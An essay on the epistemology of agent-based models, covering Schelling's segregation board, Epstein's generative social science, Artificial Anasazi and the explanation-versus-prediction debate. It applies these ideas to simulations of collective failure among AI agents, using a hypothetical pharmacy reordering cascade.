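# Agent-based models of collective failure among AI agents, as possibility proofs and as forecasts

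## What an agent-based model is and what can be claimed from one

An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many individual agents act and interact, and the researcher observes the outcome for the whole group. The agents may stand for drivers, traders, households or starlings. Each follows its own rule, usually based only on its immediate surroundings, and no central controller directs the group. Social scientists have built such models since the early 1970s to study subjects such as traffic congestion, epidemics and stock prices. The real population or institution that the modeller wants to learn about is called the target system.

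Researchers have recently started using AI agents in these models, and some of the populations collapse, exhaust a shared resource, or settle on positions that each agent alone would reject. It is an open question how much these results establish about AI systems outside the simulator. The question is older than AI agents, and it arises even for a model that its inventor played by hand on a board.

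### Schelling's board

The model's inventor, the Harvard economist Thomas Schelling, asked what pattern of housing results when people act separately on their own preferences about neighbours. His *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971) describes a board of 13 rows and 16 columns on which he scattered 138 counters at random, "stars" and "zeros" in roughly equal numbers, leaving about a third of the squares empty. He thought readers could check his work in about ten minutes with some pennies, some nickels and a large sheet of paper.

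A counter stays where it is if at least half of its neighbours, the occupants of the eight surrounding squares, are of its own kind. Otherwise it moves to the nearest empty square where that condition holds. The counters move one at a time, with no allowance for what the others will do next, until every counter meets the condition.

At the start of one run, an average of 53% of a zero's neighbours were zeros and 46% of a star's neighbours were stars, which is about what chance gives. Forty-three of the 138 counters were discontented. Schelling moved them, working from the centre of the board outwards, then moved the counters that those moves had made discontented, and so on. At the end, zeros made up five-sixths of the average zero's neighbours, and stars made up four-fifths of the average star's. The number of counters with no neighbour of the other kind had risen from 13 to 54, or from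 about a tenth of the total to about two-fifths. When he started from the top left corner instead, with the same opening position, two-thirds of the counters ended up with no neighbour of the other kind. He concluded that the order of moves considerably affects the particular outcome but has little effect on its character.

No counter needed more than half its neighbours to be like itself, and this rule did not make sorting unavoidable. If one ignores the empty squares, a chequered pattern gives every counter exactly half and would have satisfied the whole board. The counters do not reach that pattern because each move changes the neighbourhoods of others. A star that leaves a mixed area leaves the remaining stars with one fewer like neighbour, and it gives the zeros near its new square one more unlike neighbour. Some of these then move too. Boke, Sorochkin and colleagues (2025), in *The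 Varieties of Schelling Model Experience*, call this chain reaction "Schelling's avalanche" and trace it to the few agents who happen to be discontented at the start.

When Schelling's agents demanded that one-third of their neighbours be like them, he called the resulting segregation "slight". There were fewer than 1.5 like neighbours for each unlike one, compared with four or more at a demand of one-half, and he warned that his samples were small. Boke and colleagues ran his rule on a far larger board and put the tipping point, the demand at which the population shifts abruptly from a mixed to a segregated state, at about 0.3. Later accounts sometimes credit Schelling with showing that a demand for one-third is enough to produce segregation, but the later computer runs support that claim better than his own results do.

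The same study shows that Schelling's result can depend on the details of the model. Boke and colleagues varied how agents search for a new square and what they will accept there, using a much wider neighbourhood than Schelling's, and obtained 54 versions of the model. Only 14 showed the classic shift to segregation and nothing else. In another 20, segregation appeared but vanished when agents' demands were high, either because no vacancy was good enough for anyone or because everyone kept moving at random. Ten never segregated, and in the remaining ten, the outcome depended on how far the agents could look.

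*The Schelling Model* (2012), an online notebook entry, calls the model "extremely beautiful" but says it has nothing to do with how racial segregation arose in America. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, similarly object that the model leaves out structural racism, white flight and redlining (the refusal of loans to whole districts). This is a fair criticism of the model but less fair to Schelling, who said at the start that he was omitting organised discrimination and economic sorting, and that his own mechanism might rank third as a social concern.

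### When a language model makes the choice

In a language-model agent, a large language model makes the choices that a hand-written rule would otherwise make. The modeller writes a prompt that describes the agent's role and situation, the language model returns text, and the simulator turns it into an action.

*Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, 2026) makes this substitution for one of roughly 320 agents on a Schelling board. The other agents compared labels, while this one used a language model to classify each neighbour as similar or different. Its prompt gave it a passion for blue or red and a sentence from each neighbour, either "Sky is beautiful" or "Fire is beautiful". The researchers first tested four sizes of Qwen3.5, a family of models that can run on a laptop. The smallest misclassified a single sentence about the sky every time, whether its assigned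 passion was blue or red. The next size up got stuck when it had to classify three neighbours at once. The two larger models made no mistakes. In the full simulation, the share of contented agents followed the same course as in the original model, but the run took about two and a half hours instead of two seconds.

That last result deserves little weight, because one agent's contentment accounts for only about a third of a percentage point of the share that the researchers measured, and their analysis accepted confidence intervals up to ten points wide. The small models' errors are more informative. They show that comparing two labels, which previously could not go wrong, had become a step that could fail depending on the wording of a sentence and the colour of a team.

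When a language model replaces an agent's written rule, nobody can read the reason for the agent's choice. If Schelling's model produces segregation, the explanation lies in a two-sentence rule, the starting position and the order of moves, all of which can be inspected. A language model's output is computed from billions of numerical parameters, and Larooij and Törnberg argue that this opacity makes such agents poorly suited to working out what causes a collective pattern.

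The other change is that runs are harder to reproduce. Runs of a rule-based model also vary, but a modeller can repeat one exactly by fixing the random seed, the number from which the computer generates chance events. A language model normally picks its words partly at random, and a company that serves one over the internet may alter it between experiments. Blando and colleagues ran their models locally with the randomness set to zero, and still repeated every test. For simulations of people, Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, want researchers to report the whole spread of outcomes across seeds and rewordings of the prompt instead of a few selected histories. That spread helps show a result's robustness, the degree to which it survives changes that should not matter. The advice applies to any population of language-model agents, because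 a single dramatic run does not show how likely its outcome was.

### Stand-ins for people, and AI agents as the subject

Many published criticisms of these simulations concern language-model agents that stand in for human beings, as in *SocioVerse2* (2026). It puts Schelling's question about segregation to language models playing households on real census geography. On an index of Black–White separation that runs from 0 (evenly mixed) to 1 (completely separate), the simulated households ended at 0.78. A hand-written threshold rule reached 0.875, which the study counts as overshooting, and a second hand-written rule reached 0.839. Both rules overshot on a separate index for Asian and White residents. The households also gave reasons. One White family reported that there were too few White residents for its liking, but that a high safety score made up for this. *SocioVerse2* treats such statements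 as evidence of the mechanism, but they are weaker evidence than that because each stated reason is another output of the same opaque process. Larooij and Törnberg also warn that a language model may reproduce history from its training text when the modeller believes the agents are generating it afresh.

The other use is to study what a population of AI agents does, regardless of whether people would do the same. The Emergence World experiments, in which language models run simulated societies, are relevant to this question, as is all work on collective failure among AI agents. The method allows this because, as Epstein (2006) remarked in *Agent-Based Computational Models and Generative Social Science*, the agents in these models need not be individual humans.

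Only some criticisms of using language models to simulate people also apply to simulations of AI agents. Larooij and Törnberg object that language models portray social groups as stereotypes. This is a serious defect in a simulated electorate, but in a study of AI agents it is a trait of the population being studied, and removing it would make the simulation worse. Much the same is true of their worry about hallucination, the confident production of false statements. An AI agent that "remembers" an event that never happened is a bad model of a person but possibly an excellent model of an AI agent. Opacity and variation between runs are problems in both uses. Li and Tao point out that in simulations of people, the order in which agents act and the information they receive can affect the outcome more than the agents' own characteristics, and this is also a problem when simulating AI agents.

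A simulation of AI agents can run the same AI model that a company deploys, whereas simulated voters are only imitations of real ones. The modeller still has to invent the rest of the target system, including the tools the agents can use, the other software they meet and the staff who can switch them off.

Some studies don't clearly separate possibility proofs from forecasts. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) places language-model agents in a variant of Schelling's model. It suggests that a larger version could let policymakers test measures against residential segregation, but leaves the comparison with human participants to future work. Without that comparison, the findings are about language models and can't guide housing policy.

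### One failure, three claims

A collective failure is a harmful outcome for a whole population of agents that tests of each agent alone would not reveal. Suppose that forty pharmacies in one region each use an AI agent to reorder a common drug from the same wholesaler. Each agent keeps two weeks' stock and orders extra when deliveries run late, which is sensible, and each passes its tests. One week a lorry breaks down. All forty agents order extra, the wholesaler falls behind, deliveries run later still, and all forty order more. The warehouse empties, with months of stock on some shelves and none on others. No test of a single agent could have shown this, because the orders of one pharmacy do not delay its own deliveries. (An agent that ordered a million boxes by mistake would also empty the warehouse, but that is an ordinary individual fault, and an ordinary test should catch it.)

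Suppose now that a researcher has simulated the forty pharmacies and watched the warehouse run dry. Three different claims might follow:

1. Possibility proof: agents with these instructions, sharing one wholesaler, can empty its warehouse after a short delay.
2. Conditional prediction: if at least thirty of the forty pharmacies use such agents and deliveries slip by two days, the warehouse will be empty within a month in nine cases out of ten.
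3. Forecast: by 31 December 2028 this wholesaler will have run out of the drug because AI agents over-ordered it.

A possibility proof shows that stated assumptions are enough to produce an outcome, but not how likely the outcome is. To refute it, one has to show that the assumptions did not produce the result, perhaps because a programming error counted every order twice or the prompt contained an instruction to stockpile that the write-up omitted. Larooij and Törnberg recall that some findings from older agent-based models turned out to be software bugs. Neither ten years without a shortage nor ten new runs in which the warehouse stays full would refute the proof, though they would suggest that the failure is uncommon. Schelling's board is a possibility proof about cities. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) says the model shows that segregation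 from preference alone could exist, but not that real cities became segregated that way.

A conditional prediction says that an outcome will follow, or will follow with a stated probability, if specified conditions hold. To test it, one brings about those conditions and counts how often the outcome follows. If the prediction is that a shortage will follow nine times in ten when deliveries slip, one warehouse that avoids a shortage doesn't refute it. Only ten shortages in twenty independent trials would, because a true rate of nine in ten would give ten or fewer less than once in 100,000 sets of twenty trials. More runs of the same simulator test only a claim about the simulator, and Li and Tao hold that simulation outputs are by themselves only "conditional implications of the assumed mechanisms and implementation choices". A claim about pharmacies has to be tested in pharmacies where deliveries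 slip. A prediction may also need to specify many conditions. One that predicted segregation from the agents' demands alone, without specifying how they search for a new square, would have been wrong about many of Boke and colleagues' 54 boards.

A forecast is a checkable claim about what will happen in the world by a stated time. The drug-shortage forecast is wrong if the drug is still in stock at the end of 2028, or if it ran out because a factory burned down rather than for the predicted reason. If the researcher had given a probability instead, a single outcome could not refute it. We would need many such forecasts to check whether events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time.

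The distance between the conditional prediction and a forecast is a matter of arithmetic. Write F for the failure and C for the conditions:

P(F) = P(F | C) × P(C) + P(F | not C) × P(not C)

At best, the simulation supplies the 0.9 for P(F | C). Assume for simplicity that the failure never happens without the conditions, so the second term is zero. If there is a 10% chance that thirty pharmacies adopt the agents and deliveries then slip by two days before the deadline, the probability of the failure is 9%. If that chance is 80%, the probability of the failure is 72%. The simulation is the same in both cases, so the probability of the conditions has to be estimated from other evidence, such as sales figures for the software and the wholesaler's delivery records.

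## What a possibility proof establishes

A possibility proof doesn't even supply the 0.9 in that sum. Social scientists have still built a research programme on such proofs, and its best-known advocate was careful about how much he claimed for them.

### Growing a pattern from rules

Epstein calls the programme generative social science. In a 1999 article, reprinted in his 2006 book, he starts from a large-scale regularity, such as a skewed distribution of wealth or a stable price, and asks how separate agents acting on local information could have produced it. A researcher answers by building an agent-based model and checking whether the regularity appears. If it does, the agents' rules have what Epstein calls generative sufficiency, the ability to produce the pattern that needs explaining.

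His motto is "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." With G for "someone has grown it" and E for "someone has explained it", the motto reads:

¬G(x) → ¬E(x), for every pattern x

Epstein applies this only to the question of how a pattern forms. Economists often explain a pattern by proving that it is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Such a proof may explain why the pattern lasts, but it doesn't explain how people reach the equilibrium, and they may not reach it at all. Epstein (2023), in *Inverse Generative Social Science*, describes an early experiment in which two researchers at the RAND Corporation played a hundred rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both betray. The equilibrium is betrayal in every round, but one man cooperated in 68% of the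 rounds and the other in 78%.

The motto makes growing a pattern necessary for explaining it. Epstein denies that it is also sufficient, G(x) → E(x), though readers have often taken the motto to mean this. His counterexample is a short set of formulas, found by the mathematician Michael Barnsley, that draws a convincing black spleenwort fern when applied repeatedly. The formulas draw the tip first, then a few outer branches, then a piece of root, then more of the tip, and no plant grows that way. Rules that produce the right pattern are therefore only a candidate explanation.

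A pattern may also have many candidate explanations. Modellers usually write the rules and see what pattern comes out. Epstein's 2023 essay *Inverse Generative Social Science* reverses this. The researcher specifies the pattern and supplies only elementary pieces of behaviour and the ways they may combine. A program that imitates biological evolution then assembles rules from the pieces and looks for combinations that produce the pattern. The search is meant to return whole families of rule sets that all produce the same result. Epstein also notes that a standard set of epidemic equations, which doesn't represent individuals at all, can give the same infection curve as an agent-based model.

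So a good match with the pattern doesn't show which rules were at work. To identify them, Epstein wants evidence about the agents themselves, from new data or from experiments on individual behaviour.

### From the simulator to the world

Epstein points out that every computation corresponds to a logical deduction, so a run that ends in failure proves a small theorem that A implies F, where A is everything that goes into the run and F is the failure. This also holds for models that use randomness, because the random seed is part of A. A hundred runs, each with a different seed, give what Epstein calls "a distribution of theorems".

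The proof is also constructive, because the simulation produces an example of the failure and shows the steps that led to it. Anyone with the log can follow the forty pharmacies order by order until the warehouse is empty. A non-constructive proof can establish that an equilibrium exists by showing that its absence would lead to a contradiction, without finding the equilibrium.

The certainty of the theorem depends on including everything in A. For Schelling's board, A includes the starting position and the order of moves. For a population of language-model agents, it includes every parameter of the language model and every word of the prompts. A claim about the world needs a longer argument:

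1. In the simulator, A produces F.
2. The real population meets conditions that resemble A.
3. None of the remaining differences would prevent F.
4. Therefore F can happen in the real population.

The run proves only the first line. Observation can support the second. The third is the main difficulty, and Sugden's *Credible Worlds* (2000) explains why no deduction can supply it. Sugden, an economist who builds abstract models himself, wanted to know whether we can learn anything about the world from them. Suppose we carry all of Schelling's assumptions over into his conclusion. We then learn that if people lived on a checkerboard, came in exactly two colours, and met all his other assumptions, their city would be segregated. That is true, but it is a theorem about checkerboards. If we drop the assumptions to talk about Detroit, we are claiming more than the model proved.

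Sugden sees the missing step as inductive, like expecting segregation in Cleveland because Baltimore and Philadelphia are segregated. He asks whether Cleveland's geography is really any more like Baltimore's than like Schelling's board. He argues that we are entitled to more confidence in the inference the more easily we can see the model as a world that could have been real. He compares such a model to a realistic novel, in which the characters are invented but must act in character, and the events must be possible. Similarly, a model's assumptions should fit together and agree with what we know about causes.

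Sugden admits that he can't fully say what credibility consists of. His comparison also raises a problem for simulations that use language models, because these models are very good at writing realistic fiction. Most readers will find a transcript credible if it shows forty purchasing agents discussing a shortage in plausible business English, even though the prose is no evidence that the simulated wholesaler, its delivery times or stock levels resemble real ones.

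Robustness gives some help with the third line, since a result that holds under many changes to the model is more likely to hold in the world. But it covers only what somebody has varied. Sugden tried Schelling's rule on his own computer and concluded that segregation appears however mild the agents' preferences are, provided they have any at all. Boke and colleagues later found a tipping point in their own runs, which contradicts his conclusion. Muldoon, Smith and Weisberg report in *Segregation That No One Seeks* that every Schelling-like model they knew of produced segregation, across many definitions of a neighbourhood and many kinds of preference. Boke and colleagues found their exceptions by instead varying how agents choose a new square.

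It also matters whether anyone has seen F in the world. Schelling's readers already knew that American cities were segregated, and his model offered a reason to connect that fact with people's preferences about their neighbours. Sugden distinguishes this kind of reasoning from prediction, where we know only that the cause is present and infer that the effect will follow. When a collective failure has never occurred outside a simulator, we can only predict it, so our conclusion depends more on the model.

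Philosophers call an account of how something could have happened a how-possibly explanation. In *How could models possibly provide how-possibly explanations?*, Verreault-Julien (2018) says that such an account claims that something possibly explains an event, while an ordinary explanation claims that it actually does. He treats a model only as evidence for a claim of either kind. In *Toy models, dispositions, and the power to explain*, Verreault-Julien (2023) argues that a simple model may represent both the cause and the effect correctly and still only possibly explain the effect. For example, a model might attribute a warehouse's shortage to over-ordering by pharmacies' agents. The agents may really have over-ordered, and the warehouse may really have run out, even though the actual reason was a strike at the factory.

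### One counterexample is enough

A possibility proof is at its strongest against a claim that allows no exceptions. Take the claim that if every agent passes its test, the group is safe. With T(g) for "every agent in group g passes its test" and S(g) for "group g is safe", the claim and its refutation are:

Claim: for every group g, T(g) → S(g)

Refutation: there is a group g with T(g) and not S(g)

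One such group is enough, however unusual it is.

Epstein gives an example from economics, a model he built with Robert Axtell in which traders fit the textbook assumptions except that their culture changed their tastes. Each trader made only exchanges that left neither side worse off, yet the market stayed far from equilibrium. This result does not contradict the textbook theorem, which assumes fixed tastes, but it refutes the looser belief that rational traders are enough to produce an orderly market. In another of their models, about retirement, the population reached equilibrium although the great majority of its members were copying other people. Individual rationality was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for equilibrium.

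Schelling described his own checkerboard model in similar terms. In a passage that Sugden quotes, Schelling says that very simple demonstrations can sometimes discredit propositions beginning "It stands to reason that", though such propositions may still be true. On this reading, the model is only a possibility proof. Sugden thought in 2000 that this was too weak, since Schelling spends so many pages on real cafeterias and neighbourhoods. Sugden later regretted having called Schelling's approach clearly realist, but he continued to defend the idea of credible worlds.

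Schelling's remark applies to the claim about tested agents, which can mean two things. It can mean that the group's safety follows from the test results, so no further check is needed. A single simulated group of tested agents that fails refutes this, because it shows that the inference is invalid. The claim can also mean that every group of tested agents now in use is in fact safe. A simulated group isn't one of those groups, so its failure doesn't refute this until someone has argued for the second and third lines above. Simulations that run a real AI model can refute slightly more than Schelling's counters can, because their agents are real AI agents in an artificial setting. One failure there refutes the claim that every group of such agents is safe in every setting.

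A counterexample of this kind requires agents that were each tested alone and passed, but failed as a group. The test must also be one that a competent developer would have relied on. Otherwise, the simulation shows only that the test was inadequate. A study that skips individual testing and reports that the agents "seemed sensible" has not refuted the claim.

A defender of individual testing can also weaken the claim from "if every agent passes, the group is safe" to "if every agent passes, the group is usually safe", which a possibility proof can't refute. The proof doesn't show how often groups fail, because the researcher picked the settings, possibly after many others had produced nothing worth publishing. It also doesn't show how severe a real failure would be. A real wholesaler whose stock is falling can ration it or call a competitor, but a simulated one can do so only if somebody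 programmed that option. Nor does the proof show when a failure would happen, because simulations measure time in rounds, and a collapse in round 30 can't be dated until someone shows how long a round lasts in the world.

### The collapse in Long House Valley

One well-known model of collapse, Artificial Anasazi, did have dates. It simulates the people who farmed Long House Valley, in north-eastern Arizona, from about 800 until they disappeared from it around 1300. (Archaeologists now often call them Ancestral Puebloans.) The modellers, including Epstein and Axtell, wanted to know whether the environment alone could explain the disappearance or whether the explanation also needed conflict, disease or social ties.

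The modellers had unusually good data. Tree rings and other evidence gave them the water table, drought severity and potential maize harvest for each hectare in each year. Excavations showed how many households there had been and where. The modellers put simulated households where the real ones had stood in the year 800 and gave them rules for choosing a farm plot, moving house, forming new households and dying. Each household of five needed 800 kilograms of maize a year and could store maize for up to two years.

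According to Epstein, the simulated population rose and fell with the environment as the real one had, settled in similar places, and crashed around 1300. But it was generally too large, and it never disappeared. Grüne-Yanoff reports in *The Explanatory Potential of Artificial Societies* that when the modellers tried to reduce the population by changing the households' attributes, it collapsed too early. In a second version, from 2002, households differed in fertility and lifespan, and plots differed in yield. The fit improved, but even the best single run had too many households in the early centuries and still had some people in the valley at the end. The modellers concluded that the land could have fed a smaller population after 1300, and that something besides the environment had led the last inhabitants to leave.

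Janssen (2009), in *Understanding Artificial Anasazi*, rebuilt the model to find out why it fitted so well. He found that the fit came from two parameters that adjust the valley's carrying capacity, the number of households its land can feed. He also tried a much simpler model that has no decisions and sets each year's population equal to the carrying capacity. The full model, with its rules for moving and farming, fitted only modestly better.

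The settings Janssen lists show how much the parameters matter. One multiplies every harvest, and his version fit best when it was lowered from the default of 1.00 to 0.56. The other controls how much harvests vary, and it rose from 0.1 to 0.4. At the default multiplier, an ordinary year in one of the better zones yields 821 kilograms per hectare, just over what a household needs. At 0.56 the same hectare yields about 460, so an average plot no longer feeds a household and the valley supports far fewer of them. Janssen also noticed that the published description implied monthly steps while the program took yearly ones. He was right to follow the program, since a run proves something only about the assumptions in the code.

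Most of the crash, then, came from the climate record that the modellers fed in. They had set out to test an environmental account, and it is informative that this account explains so much of the crash. But because the simulated households' decisions contribute so little to the model's good fit, the fit is poor evidence that real households decided in that way. The conclusion about the last inhabitants is also weaker, because whether the land could have fed them depends on the harvest multiplier, and in the calibrated versions the multiplier has the value that best fits the population curve.

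Janssen's comparison would be a useful routine check for anyone who simulates collective failure among AI agents. If the wholesaler delivers less of the drug than patients use each day, the warehouse will empty under any ordering policy. A researcher who replaces the language-model agents with a fixed rule, such as "order what you sold yesterday", and gets the same collapse has therefore learned mostly about the drug's supply and very little about AI.

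### Is possibility cheap?

Grüne-Yanoff uses the Anasazi model to argue that results like this one explain much less than their makers suppose. He contrasts it with a car crash simulation, which divides a vehicle into small cells, measures the properties of each and applies well-confirmed laws of motion. Researchers have no comparable laws for Anasazi households and cannot observe those households. Studies of other small farming societies find that attitudes to sharing and cooperation vary widely. The model also assumes that households followed the same rules when they settled an empty valley as when most of their neighbours were leaving or dying.

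The result doesn't depend on those particular rules, since a version with individual people of various ages in place of households fits similarly well. Grüne-Yanoff says that we are close to explaining an event if it has two or three possible explanations, but that all the work remains to be done if a model can generate thousands. He calls this generative richness "not an asset, but an embarrassment". Epstein wrote in 1999 that a surplus of rival accounts would be an embarrassment of riches for most of the social sciences. *Inverse Generative Social Science* repeats the phrase and insists that such a surplus is not an embarrassment.

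Which of them is right depends on whether anyone can test the rival accounts. Grüne-Yanoff has the stronger case when the subjects are people who died seven centuries ago. AI agents are much easier to study. A researcher can record every message, put the same agent into the same situation a thousand times, and change one sentence of its instructions. Researchers can therefore treat rival accounts of why a simulated population of AI agents collapsed as ordinary hypotheses and start eliminating them.

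The count of thousands is also somewhat exaggerated. Ylikoski and Aydinonat (2014), in *Understanding with theoretical models*, argue that a model like Schelling's makes more sense as one of a cluster of related models, set against a menu of possible explanations. They distinguish causal scenarios, roughly the full story of one case, from causal mechanism schemes, roughly the general pattern that many cases could share. A thousand settings of a harvest parameter give a thousand slightly different histories of the valley, but these may all amount to one possible explanation. A new possible explanation can be useful even before anyone knows whether it applies. Investigators who have never heard of pharmacies over-ordering in response to one another's orders will look for a thief or a bad sales forecast. Aydinonat (2007), in *Models, conjectures and exploration*, claims that Schelling's model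 is only a partial and potential explanation of segregation, but that it improves our chances of finding better explanations for particular cities.

Grüne-Yanoff accepts that a simulation may still show what job some part of a system must do without showing what does it. His example is an early model of the atmosphere, built on accepted laws, whose winds broke down into chaos after about four simulated weeks. The modellers stabilised it by assuming that the air's kinetic energy is conserved, which is false because friction turns some of it into heat. They learned from the fix that something in the real atmosphere damps the instability, but not what it is. He doesn't think the Anasazi model achieves even this, because its makers said that a further factor must have emptied the valley but never added one to the model and showed that it could do so.

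All of this concerns explanation, where we know the outcome and want the cause. With a counterexample, we start from a supposed guarantee and look for a case that breaks it, and finding more such cases doesn't weaken the first. The objection that possibility is easy to show must therefore become the objection that a modeller with enough freedom can make a population do anything, so we learn nothing from the fact that one population failed.

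That objection is sometimes correct. Few people doubted that agents told to hoard would hoard. But a model can fail to produce the expected result. Artificial Anasazi did not reproduce the complete abandonment of the valley, despite its adjustable parameters, and Epstein considers these models scientific instruments because they can fail in this way. Some possibilities were also in doubt until a model demonstrated them. Sugden suggests that Schelling was targeting the belief that segregation as sharp as that of American cities requires either deliberate policy or strong prejudice. Schelling's checkerboard model was valuable because people held that belief and the model gave them a reason to stop relying on it.

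The value of a possibility proof depends on who would have thought the result impossible, and on how much the modeller varied the model to get it. A collapse among agents with ordinary instructions, in the first setting tried, should surprise more people than one found after a long search. Automated methods like Epstein's make the search much easier, which is a good reason for researchers to report how many combinations they tried. If a program tried 100,000 combinations of instructions and three led to collapse, those three still refute the claim that such agents never collapse. The other 99,997 suggest that collapse is rare among the combinations tried, though not necessarily among the instructions that companies write.

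Verreault-Julien (2023), in *Three Strategies for Salvaging Epistemic Value in Deep Neural Network Modeling*, points to a paradox in the idea that a how-possibly explanation is valuable because we can't rule it out: the less we know, the more explanations we can't rule out. He is especially concerned with explanations that come from a process nobody understands, and language-model agents are such a process. When a simulated population of them collapses, we know that the collapse happened in that run, but the researcher's explanation of it is so far only one that nobody has ruled out. A researcher who thinks that late deliveries set off the over-ordering can test this by running the forty pharmacies again with the deliveries on time.

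## Whether agent-based models can forecast

A model that explains last year's shortage may not help predict when the next one will come. Agent-based modellers argued in 2008 and 2009 about how much this matters, when they had few forecasts to point to. Economists have since produced some agent-based forecasts.

### What "predict" means

In *Why Model?*, Epstein (2008) complained that people who hear about a model immediately ask whether it can predict, and he listed sixteen other reasons to build one. Several apply to research on collective failure: a model can guide data collection, raise new questions, reveal the main uncertainties, and test how well a prevailing theory holds up when its assumptions change. For example, even if no real shortage ever occurs, researchers can learn from the simulation of forty pharmacies emptying their warehouse that delivery times are worth recording.

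Epstein also points out that the sceptic already has a model, but it is unstated, so nobody can examine its assumptions or test whether they are consistent. A developer who expects agents that pass their individual tests to be safe as a group is also relying on an unstated model.

Other items on the list, such as bounding outcomes within plausible ranges and offering options during a crisis, are harder to separate from prediction. Saying that the warehouse will hold between two and nine days' stock next month is a prediction, and it may be wrong. Epstein partly concedes this when he says that his reasons are other than prediction "at least in this bald sense".

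He supports the distinction with three examples. Plate tectonics explains earthquakes, electrostatics explains lightning, and evolution explains how species arise, but we can't use these theories to predict the date of the next earthquake, the place of the next lightning bolt, or next year's strain of flu. He says Artificial Anasazi also explains without necessarily predicting. He does not rule out prediction, and considers it most promising for statistical regularities such as the distribution of wealth or of epidemic sizes.

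Thompson and Derr (2009), in *Contra Epstein, Good Explanations Predict*, replied that Epstein's examples show the opposite. Plate tectonics both explains and predicts roughly where and when earthquakes happen, but it can neither explain nor predict an earthquake of a certain strength in a certain town on a certain day. In their view, an explanation is exactly as strong as its predictions, a symmetry that the philosopher Carl Hempel had defended in 1948.

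Thompson and Derr draw a prediction from Schelling's model. In their version, unhappy families return to a pool and get new homes at random. Families who want to live mostly among their own kind are rarely satisfied, so they keep moving and the town stays mixed. Tolerant families move only when they are isolated, and the town gradually segregates. Thompson and Derr therefore expect integrated neighbourhoods to be full of intolerant people trying to leave, and segregated ones to be full of tolerant people who are embarrassed to live there. They admit they are not sociologists, and they offer no data. Their prediction also depends on the random reassignment, and Boke and colleagues' 54 boards show how much the rule for finding a new home can matter.

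Epstein disagrees with Thompson and Derr mostly because they mean different things by "predict". Epstein mostly means naming a particular event, with its time and place. Thompson and Derr mean leading us to expect something we didn't already know, whether or not it has a date. Epstein gives examples of prediction in their sense when he explains how theory guides data collection. Maxwell's equations implied that radio waves exist before anyone had looked for them, and general relativity implied that gravity bends light. He also holds that scientific claims must be falsifiable in principle.

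Thompson and Derr would grade explanations by the number, precision and accuracy of their predictions, while Epstein asks whether plausible rules for the agents generate the pattern. A simulation can pass Epstein's test and fail theirs if its purchasing agents are very plausible but it implies nothing beyond the shortage it was built to explain. Thompson and Derr's test is better for AI populations, because language models produce plausible behaviour so easily. If over-ordering emptied the warehouse, the pharmacies' shelves should have filled up as it emptied, whereas a strike at the factory should have left both low. Anyone with the stock records can check which happened without making a forecast.

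### Seven purposes and a stricter definition

Researchers who build social simulations distinguish at least seven purposes for a model, each with its own standard of success. The model of forty pharmacies could serve any of them.

| Purpose | What a model of the forty pharmacies would have to do |
|---|---|
| Prediction | Give the date of the next shortage, or some other unknown fact, accurately enough to be useful |
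| Explanation | Trace a possible chain of causes from the agents' rules to a shortage on record |
| Description | Represent the important features of one region's pharmacies, with the evidence for each |
| Theoretical exposition | Establish in general which rules and delays empty the simulated warehouse, and survive attempts at refutation |
| Illustration | Show one clear case of over-ordering |
| Analogy | Suggest a way of thinking about something else, such as a run on a bank |
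| Social learning | Help the pharmacists and the wholesaler to build a shared picture of the problem and see where they disagree |

Of the seven modelling purposes, only prediction, explanation and description need evidence about the target system. A possibility proof is usually an illustration, but it becomes theoretical exposition if the researcher also maps when the failure does and doesn't occur in the model.

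A model that serves one purpose well needs a separate justification before anyone uses it for another. The best-known case of confusion about a model's purpose involves a simulated collapse in *The Limits to Growth*, which a group of academics published in 1972 for the Club of Rome. Their world model had no individual agents, only equations for totals such as population and resources, and it illustrated how delayed feedback could end in a steep fall in population. The book said its graphs were not exact predictions for any particular year, but many people read them as predictions, and critics attacked them on that basis. The book was partly to blame, because it also said the model was developed enough to be of some use to decision-makers and did not make clear how.

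A group of farmers in the Cévennes, in southern France, ran into the same difficulty after taking part in role-playing games about pine trees spreading into their pastures. The games, supported by an agent-based model, persuaded them to act together, and they asked to use the same model to plan their land management. The modellers had built it to provoke discussion, so they designed a new version with finer spatial detail for planning.

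An explanatory model can match existing data and still predict poorly. A modeller who adjusts a model until it matches a record will fit the chance details of that record along with the pattern, and those details won't recur.

For this reason some social simulators define prediction strictly. A model predicts if it reliably anticipates a well-defined aspect of data that the modeller does not yet know, accurately enough to be useful. "Reliably" means that users know the conditions under which the model works. The aspect can be a number, the shape of a trend, or that something will not happen. How accurate a forecast must be depends on the user. One that is wrong by a week may help a regulator but not a patient who needs the drug tomorrow.

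The requirement that the data be unknown is the demanding one. Modellers often fit a model to part of a data set and report how well it does on the rest, which they call an out-of-sample test. Under this definition, that isn't prediction, because a modeller who gets a poor result can change the model and try again, and journals are more likely to publish the attempt that worked. A forecast avoids this problem because the data don't exist yet. In 2019 social simulators published an open call for documented cases of models that had predicted useful aspects of complex social systems, and two years later nobody had replied.

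### What makes forecasting hard

A complex system can be perfectly predictable, even though complexity is the usual excuse for poor forecasts. One example is a row of cells, each black or white, in which every cell's colour at the next step depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. One of the 256 possible rules for such a row, Rule 110, is complex enough to carry out any computation, yet anyone who knows the starting row can work out every later row by applying the rule.

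Suppose someone ran rule 110, saved two successive pictures of the row and then forgot the rule. They could test all 256 possible rules and discard any that didn't turn the first picture into the second. In simulations, about 20 cells in the second picture were usually enough to leave only rule 110. They could then compute future colours exactly, as far ahead as the width of the pictures allowed. Testing every rule is infeasible for larger problems. On a flat grid where each cell responds to itself and its eight neighbours, there are 2⁵¹² possible rules, or about 10¹⁵⁴.

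The order of events also makes forecasting harder. If ten cells update one at a time in an unknown order, ten steps can unfold in (10!)¹⁰ ways, about 4 × 10⁶⁵. AI agents outside a simulator don't act in a set order either. A modeller who has some idea of which orders are likely can run a few thousand of them instead of all of them. That may be enough if, as on Schelling's board, the order affects the details much more than the general character of the result.

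Forecasters also need to know the system's starting state. If the system is chaotic, a tiny error in measuring that state grows until the forecast is useless. Some of the state may also be impossible to observe. For example, an inspector can count the boxes in forty pharmacies without learning what each purchasing agent has stored in its memory.

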